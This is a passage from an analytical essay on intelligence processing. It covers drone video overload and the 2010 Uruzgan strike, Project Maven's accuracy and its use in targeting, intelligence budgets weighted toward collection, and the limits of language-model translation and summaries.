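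He was largely right about the volume. But before the 2010 air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, the best-documented fatal mistake involving drone video, several people watched the same footage for hours and disagreed about what it showed. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used software to find objects in video that nobody had time to watch. It was much less suited to settling disagreements like that one.

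### Who watched the video

*The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), a RAND study, describes how the Air Force handled video from its Predator and Reaper drones. A pilot and a sensor operator, who aimed the camera, controlled each aircraft by satellite from the United States. A separate team of analysts watched the same video, often from another state. Under a supervisor, one analyst kept their eyes on the screen and another person exchanged messages with the aircraft's crew and the troops on the ground. The team typed what they saw into chat rooms and saved still images, which an editor used to write a report.

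Official standards called for seven people in this crew, although three or four was more typical. A patrol kept a drone over an area day and night and was officially allotted 30 video analysts. A week has 168 hours, about 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so filling seven seats continuously takes about 30 people. Pilots, mechanics and everybody else could bring the total for one patrol to as many as 192.

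Defense Industry Daily reported 39 drone patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan, with plans for 50 by 2011, and the Pentagon later raised the goal to 65. At 30 analysts each, 65 patrols would need 1,950 people just to watch video. In 2009, Air Force drones recorded about 24 years of video (210,000 hours) over the two countries, nearly three times as much as in 2007, according to GrogNews' *Data Overload from UAVs* (2010). American drones recorded 327,000 hours in 2011, according to a Modern War Institute essay by Richard Shultz, a professor of international politics, and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command. The essay also cites an estimate of about 700,000 hours in 2017 for US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. These figures cover different fleets and areas, so they show only roughly how fast the volume grew.

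Wide-area cameras threatened to increase analysts' workload much faster than new patrols did. An ordinary drone camera shows a small patch of ground. Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras for the Reaper, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second and could transmit ten or more separate views. Its planned successor, ARGUS, with a 1.8-gigapixel camera, could cover more than 100 square kilometres and provide 65 views. RAND reported a projection that the total number of views would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015. Assigning 30 analysts to each of 3,900 views would take 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force.

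RAND called this a "fictitious 'scare number'", because the Air Force would never have staffed every view in the same way. Using the smaller crews typical in practice would have halved the figure. The calculation still shows that hiring could not solve the problem, since a single new camera could add 65 views and no plausible increase in recruitment could match that.

### Watched, stored and ignored

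Accounts differ on how much of the video people watched. GrogNews reported that in 2009 analysts watched every second of the Air Force's footage live, while Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody looked at most of the data from drones' sensors. Part of the explanation is that by 2016 the military was also flying many smaller drones, for which it had not provided analysts. When Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, watched video from some of them in Baghdad that year, he asked who was analysing it and learned that no one was.

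Watching video once also leaves much of its information unused. The briefing *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value* cites British studies in which people watching live extracted only 30% of the available intelligence. The rest could become useful later. After a roadside bombing in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted the bomb and where they had come from. As with stored telephone records, the archive was most valuable when analysts knew from an event where to look. Otherwise, searching old footage would have taken nearly as long as watching it live.

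Having each analyst watch more screens would have required fewer analysts but led to more mistakes. RAND describes British experiments from the early 1970s in which people watched staged prison footage and pressed a button when they saw something suspicious. They noticed every incident with one screen, 83–84% with four or nine, and 64% or fewer with 16. Detection also declined with time, in one test from 71% of incidents in the first hour to 62% in the second.

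*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) described a 25-year-old Air Force lieutenant at an intelligence centre in Virginia who worked 12 hours a day with ten television screens overhead and up to 30 chat conversations open. He sometimes used the telephone while talking to a pilot by headset and typing in a chat. A 23-year-old colleague said his brain hurt after work the way feet ache after a long march.

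The prison experiments probably understate how much such analysts miss, because the staged incidents were fairly frequent and people overlook more targets when targets are rare. However, the experiments did not measure the lieutenant's error rate, since he was following many missions at once rather than searching one feed for a target. The results support the Air Force's practice of assigning at least one analyst to each live feed, but that practice made the shortage of analysts worse.

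### The Uruzgan strike

At three in the morning on 21 February 2010, American Special Forces and Afghan troops landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They found the village deserted and intercepted radio calls urging fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles away, an American gunship had spotted vehicles driving towards them. A Predator crew in Nevada, helped by analysts in Florida known as screeners, began following the vehicles and took over the watch when the gunship ran low on fuel.

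At 8:46 two American helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), says the strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12. The passengers included students returning to university, people with medical appointments and men looking for work in Iran, according to the Geographical Imaginations essay *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

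Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses the investigation's transcripts and chat records to follow the messages minute by minute. At 5:34 the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a man with a rifle. The screeners reported a "possible weapon" in the same pick-up truck, and the pilot immediately told the air controller travelling with the ground troops.

At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near another vehicle. The crew's mission coordinator read the message aloud, and the sensor operator swore and asked where. He doubted that children would be out at that hour and suggested the figure might be a teenager. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not rifles. At 5:38 they reported two children, and the pilot told the controller there were "two possible children". Three minutes later, after what looked like a scuffle in the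 truck, the pilot radioed that the crew had seen a "potential use of human shields", without first checking this with the screeners.

The reports of children became less alarming as the crew, the screeners and the controller discussed them. According to *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022), a study based on the investigation's transcripts, they eventually settled on "adolescents". The controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous as an adult. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, a crew member took this as a sign that they were Taliban, although dawn prayer is normal for Muslims.

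### Overload or expectation

Some officials later blamed information overload. Shanker and Richtel reported that the Predator team had to watch video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges, and failed to concentrate on solid reports of children. A senior officer briefed on the inquiry told them that the deaths would have been prevented "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

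The transcript does not fit this explanation well. The crew read the chat message about children aloud and argued about it almost at once. Two minutes earlier, the same screeners had reported a weapon through the same channel. An overloaded crew might have missed either message, but this crew accepted the one that fitted its view of the vehicles and disputed the one that did not. The pilot and the sensor operator did, though, believe they had seen the rifle themselves, and they had not seen a child.

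There was also time to reconsider, since the strike took place more than three hours after the first report of a child. By then the vehicles had been driving west for almost three hours and were 21 km from Khod. The crew had described this movement as "flanking", and the ground commander thought so too.

A simplified calculation shows how an expectation can make evidence almost useless. Suppose the crew thought there was a 95% chance that the vehicles were hostile. If only 5% of hostile convoys carried children, compared with 50% of civilian ones, a reliable report of a child would reduce this to about 66%:

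0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66.

But if the crew believed that 40% of hostile convoys carried children, as fighters or human shields, the same report would leave the chance that the convoy was hostile at about 94%. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. Someone who can already explain why a hostile convoy would carry a child has little reason to change their mind on seeing one.

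The investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, put more weight on these errors of judgement. It found that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that the crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting the convoy was not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The published summary cites shortcomings in training, communication and decision-making. A US Air Force statement (2010) lists much the same problems, along with the experience of the people involved. Neither document lists overload as a cause.

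Overload is a better explanation of what happened at the Special Forces command post in Kandahar. The captain on duty that night usually followed eight to ten operations at once, had been in the post for three weeks and had little training. After 5:36 he made no entry in the mission log for about two hours. But Uruzgan was the main operation that night, he was watching some of the video, and he chose not to wake any of the three more senior officers. Even with fewer operations to follow, he might have seen no reason to question the ground commander's view.

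The crew also had too little precise information. Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, a spokesman for US forces, said that the drone's camera could show only a handful of people in the back of the pick-up, because the others were in closed cars (CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*). The screeners agreed with the crew that some passengers were carrying rifles, but nobody found any weapons after the strike. Heather Linebaugh, a former Air Force imagery analyst quoted in CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, wrote that drone video was often too blurred for analysts to tell a weapon from a shovel.

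The screeners' supervisor doubled the number of people watching that morning, but the extra analysts saw the same blurred pictures. Wrong expectations that filled the gaps in poor evidence therefore explain the strike better than the volume of messages does. Holder cautions that this one incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, because no comparable transcript of a drone crew at work is public.

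### Why the Pentagon started with video

Before Maven, RAND's *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)* (Cordova, Millard and colleagues, 2013) recommended using software to direct analysts' attention by picking out significant frames and focusing on specific kinds of target. By 2016 commercial software had become much better at recognizing objects in images, partly because companies wanted to build self-driving cars.

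In October 2016, after Kendall's visit and complaints from troops, Pentagon intelligence officials set up a working group on automation. It visited leading technology companies and showed Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work a demonstration in which software put dots on vehicles. Work asked for a formal proposal, and on 26 April 2017 he signed a memorandum creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan directed it, and Marine Corps Colonel Drew Cukor led its six founding members.

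Experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem that involved a lot of data and in which occasional errors would not endanger lives. Video seemed to meet these conditions, because analysts spent much of their day counting vehicles and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. But Allen pointed out that the military could use the same video to decide whether a person was taking part in fighting and could therefore be attacked, so the problem remained narrow and fairly harmless only while the software did no more than count.

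### How Maven learned to find objects

The first software had to recognize 38 categories of object. The team built it with deep learning, a method in which a program learns from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. The process had five steps:

1. People went through frames of drone video and marked the objects in them by category. They labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018.
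2. Developers trained a detector on these images. The program guessed where the objects were and what they were, compared its guesses with the human labels, and adjusted its internal settings to reduce the errors. It repeated this many times.
3. The detector ran on new video and drew boxes around the objects it recognized, which users could also see on a map.
4. Analysts and troops told Maven's engineers, some of whom worked beside them, about missed objects and wrong labels.
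5. The developers used this feedback and new footage to train an improved version.

The training images needed to show objects from different heights and angles and at different levels of detail, because a detector trained on clear pictures of trucks from directly above may fail on a blurred truck seen from the side. Moving the footage was slow because the military stored it in separate systems that could not exchange data. Engineers had to mail hard drives to units in the field and ask them to copy their best video. At times the team had 50 or more drives in transit.

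In early December 2017, just over six months after receiving its funding, the team delivered its first software to analysts supporting drone missions against the Islamic State group. The project had cost about $70 million.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Within weeks of the first delivery, Allen called Maven's success "frankly incredible" and cited strong praise from its users. Shultz and Clarke, however, report that naval special forces, the first unit to receive the software, were not immediately impressed, and that only about 50% of its detections were accurate at the time. Clarke's command was Maven's main partner and had reasons to present it favourably, so his admission is more convincing than the early praise.

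If the figure means that half the boxes were correct, it measures precision, not how many objects the software missed. That precision would have been very good in the earlier example about rare targets, but it is poor for something as common as cars on a busy road. An analyst who had to check every box might have counted the cars faster without the software.

The software also had difficulty telling men, women and children apart. In Uruzgan, the people watching already knew where the vehicles and many of the passengers were, but they disagreed about the passengers' ages and intentions. Maven's first version could have drawn boxes around the right people without helping to resolve that disagreement.

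Shultz and Clarke reported that accuracy later improved, but gave no new figure. In a comparison Bloomberg published in February 2024, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's figure was closer to 60% and fell below 30% in snow. These results are out of date, because image recognition has advanced and the developers have retrained the software since then, but they still show that a single accuracy figure can be misleading when accuracy depends on the weather.

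### From a video aid to a targeting system

Google supplied some of Maven's early software, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The project later expanded far beyond video. Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, shows detections from drones, satellites and other sensors on one map with the positions of friendly forces. A user can select an object, propose it as a target and send the proposal to the people who approve strikes and assign weapons. Bloomberg reported that American forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

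In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in March 2025. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over Maven's work on images, said that the system had more than 20,000 users, over twice as many as in January. In March 2026 Reuters reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had decided to make it a formal programme with long-term funding. This growth is good evidence that commanders find the system useful, but not that its detections are accurate.

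The best-known estimate of how many staff Maven saves comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. She reported that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is not controlled, because the corps drew its experience with Maven largely from exercises, and communications and weapons had also changed since 2003. The saving is probably large, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of it is due to the software.

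### Checking what the software proposes

Probasco also described the corps' goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. They could have even less time for each decision, because some of the 20 would have other work. The software would do most of the work of finding objects, so the unit could move only as fast as people could check them.

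Suppose the system proposes 1,000 targets in an hour, 600 of them genuine, and reviewers correctly judge 84% of both the genuine and the false ones. They would approve 504 genuine targets and 64 false ones, so about one in nine approved targets would be wrong. This assumes that reviewers are as accurate at 72 seconds per target as they would be with more time. It also assumes that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, although a blurred image or a decoy could mislead both.

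A better detector would make fewer false proposals, and reviewers could check the rest more carefully if commanders let them keep the time saved. But commanders could instead use the detector to examine a larger area, which would produce more proposals for the same number of reviewers. Reviewers also can't settle every proposal by looking at the image longer. In Uruzgan, a drone crew, a team of screeners and a ground commander had more than three hours to judge three vehicles, and the approved target was still wrong.

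## Why intelligence budgets favour collection

The Pentagon bought camera drones for years before it spent $70 million on Project Maven's first software for analysing their video. American officials have criticized this order of spending since at least March 1971, when staff of the Office of Management and Budget and the National Security Council finished *A Review of the Intelligence Community* for President Richard Nixon. Historians usually call it the Schlesinger report, after James Schlesinger, the budget official who played the main part in it. According to the CIA's 2008 retrospective, *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, it was the first report to examine how satellites, interception and other "technical collection" were affecting the intelligence agencies.

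### The Schlesinger report

Schlesinger's team found that the cost of American intelligence had almost doubled in ten years and that collection had grown spectacularly, without "a commensurate improvement in the scope and overall quality of intelligence products". Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so if the team did not adjust for inflation, the real increase was closer to 50 percent. The government still withholds the dollar amounts and the share of the 1972 budget that went to collection.

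The team made an exception for satellite photographs, which had greatly improved knowledge of other countries' weapons. It saw no similar gain in knowledge of foreign governments' intentions.

Its explanation began with officials, who often failed to specify what intelligence they needed. Analysts could not tell what officials would ask for next, so they encouraged collectors to send everything, and collectors concentrated on quantity. Agencies regarded their own collection programmes as the best way to survive, so they bought competing systems and kept old ones running. When officials complained about poor assessments, agencies commonly asked for more collection. Analysts were "swamped with data" and had weak career prospects.

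The CIA's director, Richard Helms, had expressed similar priorities two years earlier in his *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President-Elect Nixon* (1969). He wanted a satellite that could send pictures to Washington almost instantly, although he expected it to be expensive and thought it might burden the facilities for interpreting photographs. He was more tentative about research and analysis, whose resources could "perhaps be strengthened". Helms may have been right about the satellite, because existing ones dropped their film to earth in capsules, which was too slow for a crisis.

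The team's account is plausible, but it offered little evidence that the quality of intelligence had failed to keep up. It mainly listed possibilities that the agencies had tended to overlook, such as a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and North Vietnam's large-scale use of the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville to supply its forces. According to Thomas Ahern's CIA history *Good Questions, Wrong Answers*, CIA analysts underestimated the Sihanoukville shipments until the agency obtained shipping documents in 1970. New collection corrected that mistake, although military analysts had already made higher estimates from the evidence available.

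The CIA also disputed the figures on cost. CIA's *Intelligence Community Management in the Face of Cost Growth* records that an official named Duckett presented charts to "destroy the myth presented in the OMB report". The charts showed steady costs until 1971 for the agency's technical programmes, including its part of the satellite programme. But the CIA's director controlled only 15% of the intelligence budget and the Defense Department controlled the rest, so costs could have risen quickly elsewhere.

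Schlesinger's team expected most savings to come from merging overlapping collection programmes. For analysis, it recommended steps it described as comparatively inexpensive: promoting good analysts without making them supervisors, inviting outsiders to review the agencies' main assumptions, paying for research on methods and encouraging competition between analytical offices. The team thought such improvements were much more likely if somebody had authority over all the agencies. Its most radical option was a director of national intelligence who would control most of the budget.

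Nixon approved a weaker version, in which the CIA's director would review the other agencies' budgets but not control them. In a memorandum, an aide warned Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to expect a fierce bureaucratic fight. Kissinger wrote on the memorandum that he had "no intention to bleed over it". The State Department published it in the same volume as Helms's memorandum.

In November 1971 Nixon gave the CIA's director formal responsibility for reviewing the intelligence agencies, according to the Church Committee, which investigated the agencies for the Senate in the 1970s. The CIA retrospective lists several other results, including a new assistant secretary of defence for intelligence, a mapping agency and closer control of the armed services' codebreakers. These changes mostly concerned management and collection, not the inexpensive steps for analysts. One of those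 steps, a group to compare American and foreign military strength, did survive and moved to the Pentagon in 1973. The United States did not create a director of national intelligence until after the September 11 attacks.

### Three later reviews

In the 1990s Congress asked the Aspin-Brown Commission whether spending on collection and analysis was seriously out of line with the country's needs. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a chapter of the commission's 1996 report, shows that total intelligence spending rose by 125% after inflation between 1980 and 1989, then fell to 80% above its 1980 level. By then, other defence spending was 4% below its 1980 level.

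These figures show that intelligence competed well for money, but not which parts of it did. The commission's staff sorted the budget into seven areas but published no amounts. Four of the areas combined a type of collection with its processing, so even the amounts would not have shown how much the agencies spent on collection and how much on processing.

The commission looked for a formula for the right level of spending and concluded that any precise one would be too simple. It found that secretaries of defence had generally started with the previous year's figure and adjusted it. One of its main worries was that staff costs were crowding out investment in new technology, which was almost the opposite of Schlesinger's concern. It proposed letting agencies replace employees whose skills they no longer needed, which it estimated could save $2–3 billion over ten years. Both reviews could be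 right, because many of the employees were not analysts, and an agency can have too many staff overall but too few who can read a particular language.

*IC21*, a House intelligence committee study also from 1996, criticized how separate agencies managed each type of collection and competed for money. It proposed a single technical collection agency, whose head could have compared satellites with interception. Congress did not create one. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* (2004) attributes the lack of major reform from within the agencies to the CIA director's limited authority and the influence of the State and Defense departments. In 1996, more than 85% of intelligence money was still outside the director's control.

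The third review concerned the Future Imagery Architecture, a new generation of spy satellites that the government ordered in the late 1990s to take many more pictures. In December 2000, a commission on the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, which had to interpret the pictures, reported that the government had not provided enough money to use them. The commission agreed with critics that the agencies planned satellites before considering what to do with the results.

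This is stronger evidence of a lopsided budget than the two reviews of 1996, because it compares one collection system with the means to use its pictures. But the programme produced fewer pictures than expected. Boeing's optical satellites ran years late and billions of dollars over budget, and the government cancelled them in 2005. The imagery agency is now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

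### What the published budgets show

The only public breakdown by function comes from the secret budget request for fiscal 2013, which Snowden leaked and *The Washington Post* published in part in August 2013. The $52.6 billion request divided spending among collection, processing and exploitation, analysis, and management and support. Collection was the largest category. But the request covered only the National Intelligence Program, which pays for the CIA and for other agencies' work for national leaders. It left out the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations.

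ODNI's *IC Budget* explains that the law has required the government to publish the national intelligence programme's total each year since 2007. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for it in fiscal 2026, up from $73.3 billion the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) reports that the military programme received $30.9 billion and that all other details remain secret. Together the programmes received $109 billion.

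ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) confirms that the administration has requested $81.9 billion for the national programme for fiscal 2027. The administration has also requested $50 billion for the military programme. Most of the $23 billion increase would go to military intelligence. That money could pay for drones, people to watch their video or software to replace some of those people, but the totals don't show which.

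### Incentives to collect more

Collection hardware has influential supporters. In 1996 the agency that runs American spy satellites had the largest budget of any intelligence programme but almost no federal employees, because private contractors did most of the work. Contractors can lobby for the next satellite, and legislators can defend the jobs it provides. In 2012 the Air Force proposed retiring some of its Global Hawk surveillance drones because the older U-2 plane could do the work more cheaply. The manufacturer lobbied against the plan, and Congress made the Air Force keep flying the drones. This case shows that hardware is hard to cut, but because the choice was between two collection systems, it doesn't show that hardware takes money from analysts.

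Collectors also have a large say in their own budgets. In 1971 a board of agency heads set priorities for collection, and Schlesinger's team found that the board's members avoided hard questions about one another's programmes and simply added their requests together. The CIA's director could not be an impartial judge, because his own agency ran large collection programmes. One of the team's options would have moved most of those programmes to a new agency. In comments attached to OMB's report, the CIA objected that separating analysts from collectors would be a great mistake. The objection has some merit, since analysts who work closely with collectors can tell them what is missing.

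Officials who request intelligence do not pay for it. Both the Schlesinger and Aspin-Brown reviews described intelligence as a "free good", meaning that its users have no financial reason to limit their requests. Suppose a department can ask for ten reports, worth $10,000, $9,000 and so on down to $1,000, and each costs an intelligence agency $5,500 to produce. If the reports are free, the department asks for all ten. Together they are worth $55,000 and cost $55,000, so the government gains nothing. If the department had to pay, it would ask for only the five most valuable reports, which are worth $40,000 and cost $27,500, and the government would gain $12,500.

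The Aspin-Brown Commission considered charging departments for reports but rejected the idea. Agencies would have struggled to put a price on an analysis or a map, and a department might have spent its allowance before an urgent warning arrived.

Martha Feldman and James March, who studied organizations, described the same problem outside intelligence in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). They argued that organizations routinely gather information they do not use, and ask for more while ignoring what they have. One of their explanations is that the people who request information often do not bear the cost of gathering it. Another is that requesting information is a visible sign of careful decision-making, even when the information does not affect the decision. For example, an official who orders more surveillance before a summit looks diligent even if nobody reads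 the results.

Their third explanation concerns blame. People judge decisions afterwards, when they know which information would have helped, so officials have more to fear from lacking something useful than from gathering something useless. A gap in coverage, such as the 39 days without photographs of San Cristóbal in Cuba, is also easy to describe to a congressional committee. Responsibility for an unread file is often harder to assign, as it was with the Phoenix memorandum, which several people handled.

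However, inquiries also criticize agencies for failing to use information they already have. After September 11, the US government created a new centre for analysts and also began collecting Americans' telephone records. Fear of blame may therefore sometimes increase spending on both collection and analysis.

The last incentive is often a good reason to collect. An analyst can study a stored photograph next year, but nobody can go back and take one that was missed. The National Academies' committee made a similar point about past communications that no company has kept. Collection systems also take years to build, so a government has to order them before it knows exactly what it will need. This argument is strong for tracking a missile programme that develops over ten years but weak for warnings, because a text about a raid on Thursday is of little use if nobody reads it before then.

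### What the next dollar would buy

These incentives could make agencies overspend on collection, but spending a large share of the budget on collection does not prove that they have. Satellites cost far more than people, so an agency could spend most of its money on satellites and still have all the analysts it could use. If a satellite costs $1 billion and an analyst costs $200,000 a year, the price of one satellite would pay 1,000 analysts for five years.

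What matters is how much an extra dollar would add in each place. Let *V* be the value of an agency's intelligence, *C* its spending on collection and *A* its spending on analysis, including processing. With a fixed total budget, the agency gets the most value when an extra dollar adds the same amount to either. Suppose, for illustration, that

*V* = *C*^*k* × *A*^(1 − *k*).

The best share for collection is then *k*. If *k* is 0.8, for example, the agency should spend 80% of its money on collection. A published budget would show the actual share but not *k*, so even a complete breakdown could not settle whether the agency spends too much on collection.

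In the earlier example of 14 reviewers, the answer depends on the order in which they open flagged items. If the order is random, adding one reviewer finds about 0.09 extra targets a day, while collecting a second million items with 5 targets reduces the number found. If they open the highest-scoring items first, collecting the second million helps, and the agency would need hundreds more reviewers to find as many targets in the first million alone. A better ranking could therefore make further collection worth buying.

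Intelligence agencies have sometimes needed to collect more information and sometimes needed more staff to process what they had. In the late 1950s American analysts disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and hiring more analysts would probably not have settled the question. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 missile launchers, far fewer than many officials had feared. By contrast, the US Navy in 1941 already had thousands of Japanese naval messages and needed more codebreakers. MI5's officials described a similar shortage of staff and tools in 2010.

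Some improvements to analysis cost very little. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy scores by 6–11% in each of four years of a forecasting competition run for American intelligence agencies. The competition used volunteers and questions with clear answers, so professional analysts might gain less, but the training was so cheap that even a much smaller improvement could justify it. Schlesinger's team had recommended research on methods in 1971.

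None of this evidence directly compares the two kinds of spending. Schlesinger's team acknowledged that even if officials could measure the benefits of intelligence, they would struggle to trace an improvement to a particular change in spending. An agency could still learn something by having experienced analysts read a random sample of its unread material. If they often found something that would have changed a report, the agency would have a reason to spend its next dollar on analysts. If they rarely did, it would still have to check whether the unread material contained little of value or the valuable items, such as evidence of a terrorist attack, were too rare for a sample to catch.

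## Machine sorting and summaries: what they fix and what they miss

Agencies that cannot hire enough people to read what they collect can now buy software to process it. Much of this software uses language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to translate, search, summarize and write. These models can clear backlogs too large for any realistic number of people. They help less when people have already read the evidence and misjudged it, and they add the risk that a reader won't notice what a summary leaves out.

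### What is in use and what is planned

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year, including data processing and translation, and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* describes the projects as tests, so the figure does not show that 300 tools are in daily use. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human took part in writing the report. This shows that software can produce a report, but not whether the report was accurate or useful.

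Ellis also announced that the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analysis platforms within two years. They would draft key judgments, edit text, check drafts against professional standards and flag trends. Within ten years, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. Choosing key judgments, the main conclusions at the front of an assessment, is a large part of analysts' thinking, yet Ellis said the coworkers would not do that thinking for them.

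The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has gone further in daily use. In 2025 its director, Frank Whitworth, said the agency put a standard notice on some products stating that what the reader saw "has not been touched by human hands" (Breaking Defense, *‘No human hands’*). A commander who reads the notice knows to be careful but not what the software missed. NGA has said it was preparing to use generative AI, the kind that writes text.

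Outside reviews have mostly looked at management. An evaluation summarized in the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) found that the agency's analysts and military commands were using Project Maven in their operations, but the agency had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop first. The summary gives no error rates. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that ten of the 15 AI requirements Congress had set for the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could not go ahead until ODNI acted. Of the other five, the FBI had completed three and the DEA four.

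### Translation, search and ranking

In the depot case, the text waited 21 hours for a linguist. Software could have produced a rough translation in seconds. If the later steps had still taken as long as they did, the minister would have had 30 hours' warning instead of nine, but it would have been just as vague.

Translation software saves time even when a person has to check the result. If the 14 reviewers in the worked example could check each flag in half the time, they would open 2,800 a day and find about 2.5 true targets instead of 1.26. If mistranslation hid one target in ten, they would still find about 2.3. Anyone who suspects a mistranslation can go back to the original, but a fluent sentence gives a reader who does not know the language little reason to suspect one.

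Search by meaning can find documents that do not contain the searcher's own words, the kind that the legal staff in Blair and Maron's study missed. A language model can match a question about fuel storage to a message about "the tanks behind the fence", but it might not find a message that uses "piano" as a code word for the tanks.

Ranking raises precision among the items people open, so it can matter more than speed. But a program ranks messages by criteria somebody has set, or by what past reviewers found useful. With the watch officer's priorities, it would probably have put the piano text near the bottom, as she did. She also noticed the changed date, which the program would have detected only if its designers had thought to check for that.

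### What a summary leaves out

When 1,000 texts are waiting, a manager can at least see the backlog and ask for more linguists or have someone read a sample. Once software has summarized all 1,000, the backlog is zero. Any text the summary omitted counts as processed, and nothing on the page shows that it existed. The FBI's computer system had a similar effect in 2001, when an analyst closed the lead from the Phoenix memorandum before anyone had researched it.

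Omissions are also harder to check than errors. If a summary cites a message for a doubtful claim, the reader can open that message. To find an omission, the reader has to search the messages the summary does not cite. If a summary cites 20 of 1,000 messages and one of the other 980 matters, a reader who checks 50 of those 980 at random has about a 5% chance of finding it.

The risk of losing important items grows when people summarize summaries. If each summary keeps 90% of the important items it receives, about 73% remain after three rounds. This assumes that the omissions are unrelated. In practice, a program may keep nearly everything that matches its instructions and repeatedly drop the one item that doesn't.

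Most public evidence on these errors comes from outside intelligence. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Several models often turned a limited finding into a general one, for example by changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". Three did so in 26–73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. An intelligence summary that changed "a source claims" to "Hamas plans" would mislead its reader in the same way.

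A second model could check the first one's summary for omissions, but models have been poor at noticing what is missing. For *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked which parts were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that combines the share of omissions found with the share of its answers that were correct. The documents averaged only a few thousand words. One explanation is that these models work by attending to the text they are given, and a gap contains no text to attend to.

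The models in both studies have since been replaced, so the error rates are probably out of date. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that, among the models they tested, newer ones tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, so the problem may not disappear by itself.

An agency could measure omissions itself by planting 100 messages of known importance in the stream and counting how many reach the summary. If all 100 did, it could be fairly confident that the omission rate for such messages was below 3%. But the people planting the messages would choose threats they had already thought of, so the test would reveal little about how often the summary omits other threats.

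### Trusting the machine's answer

People can, in principle, reject a machine's recommendation. A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether 44 doctors in Pakistan would do so. The doctors, who had all taken a course on using AI, each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice.

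In this small trial, training and the freedom to disagree did not fully protect the misled doctors. Because both groups had advice, the trial does not show that those doctors would have done better alone. Half of their cases contained planted errors, which should have made the advice look suspicious. Analysts using software that is nearly always right would have less reason to keep checking it.

Analysts may also become less able to check a machine's output. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) warned that analysts' skills could weaken as they adopted AI. They suggested building datasets on which analysts could practise recognizing useful information themselves.

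### The plan that Israel had read

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through Israel's border barrier, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel was monitoring Gaza with cameras, sensors and intercepted communications, and had held a detailed copy of the attack plan for more than a year.

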